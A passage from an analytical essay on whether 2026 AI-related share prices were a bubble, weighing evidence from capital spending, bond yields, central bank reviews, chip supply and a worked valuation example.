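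That is useful evidence of what managers believe, but it cannot show that their beliefs are reasonable, because the inference depends on the spending being rational. Managers may also spend heavily because they fear falling behind a rival. Wachter and Wachter themselves warn that the companies risk bankruptcy if profits do not grow to match the spending.

Bond yields provide a separate check on how much growth investors expect from AI. If investors expected AI to make the whole economy grow much faster, yields should rise when developers release better models. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, found that yields fell around major releases. They interpret this as a sign that investors lowered their growth forecasts, or became less worried about AI causing an existential catastrophe, or both. Lower growth forecasts would make soaring AI share prices harder to justify,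 though AI companies could still prosper by taking profits from other companies.

Some researchers combine the two views. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, conclude from several tests that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in parts of the market. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, argues that even overvaluation can have lasting benefits, because high prices encourage companies to build. The new capital makes its owners richer, so they save more, which lowers the return that investors require. The economy can keep the extra capital after share prices fall if the optimism lasts long enough, but it returns to where it started if the optimism fades too early.

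Official assessments have mostly warned of a possible fall without calling prices irrational. *ECB warns on stretched AI valuations and sovereign debt risks* reports that the European Central Bank said in its financial stability review that sentiment could shift abruptly if AI companies' earnings disappointed. Oninvest's *Fear of lost profits led to inflated valuations of bigtechs, ECB confident* reports that the bank considered valuations questionable but did not think a bubble had formed, because AI companies were highly profitable.

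Andersson and colleagues, who work at the bank but were giving their own views, went further in August 2026. They expected a correction whether or not prices were rational, since both Pástor and Veronesi's theory and theories of overconfidence predict one. Gutierrez and Ready's criticism weakens half of that argument. The SOX fell a long way in the following months, but this does not show whether prices were rational, because Andersson and colleagues expected a fall either way.

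### Observations that would separate the two views

If AI companies had discovered the limit of their market, as firms do in Barbarino and Jovanovic's model, the clearest sign would be idle equipment. Data centres would be partly empty and the price of renting computing power would collapse. By early December 2026 this had not happened, and chips and memory were still scarce. Share prices fell without an observed glut, though investors may have been anticipating one.

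Idle equipment would not prove a bubble, because fairly priced investments can also fail. Low share prices despite full data centres would be stronger evidence. *The biggest bet in history* (2026) calculates that the equipment bought from 2024 to 2027 must earn a gross profit of about $480–667 billion a year to pay for itself. If AI companies met that target and suppliers' shares still stayed far below their June peak, buyers in June had probably paid more than even a successful boom could justify, unless investors had since come to demand a much higher return for risk.

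Later returns could in principle settle that point, but the expected difference is too small to detect in practice. Shares should earn more than usual after a fall if investors are demanding more for risk, but only the usual return if the price has merely become sensible again. Wachter and Wachter estimate that AI adds about three percentage points a year to the reward for owning shares. If chip shares' yearly returns vary by 40 percentage points, distinguishing three points from chance would take about 700 years of data.

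A more practical test uses forecasts that people wrote down before prices fell. The earlier valuation example gives a value of 310 if fast growth lasts two years, 407 for three, 531 for four and 688 for five. If well-informed forecasters had thought these four outcomes equally likely, a fair price would have been the average, 484. Shares priced at 500 would then have been close to fair value, even if growth stopped after two years and they fell 38%. A price of 800 would have been a bubble even if growth lasted five years, because no reasonable forecast supported it. The adding-up test for disk-drive makers works the same way, and investors can apply it before a crash.
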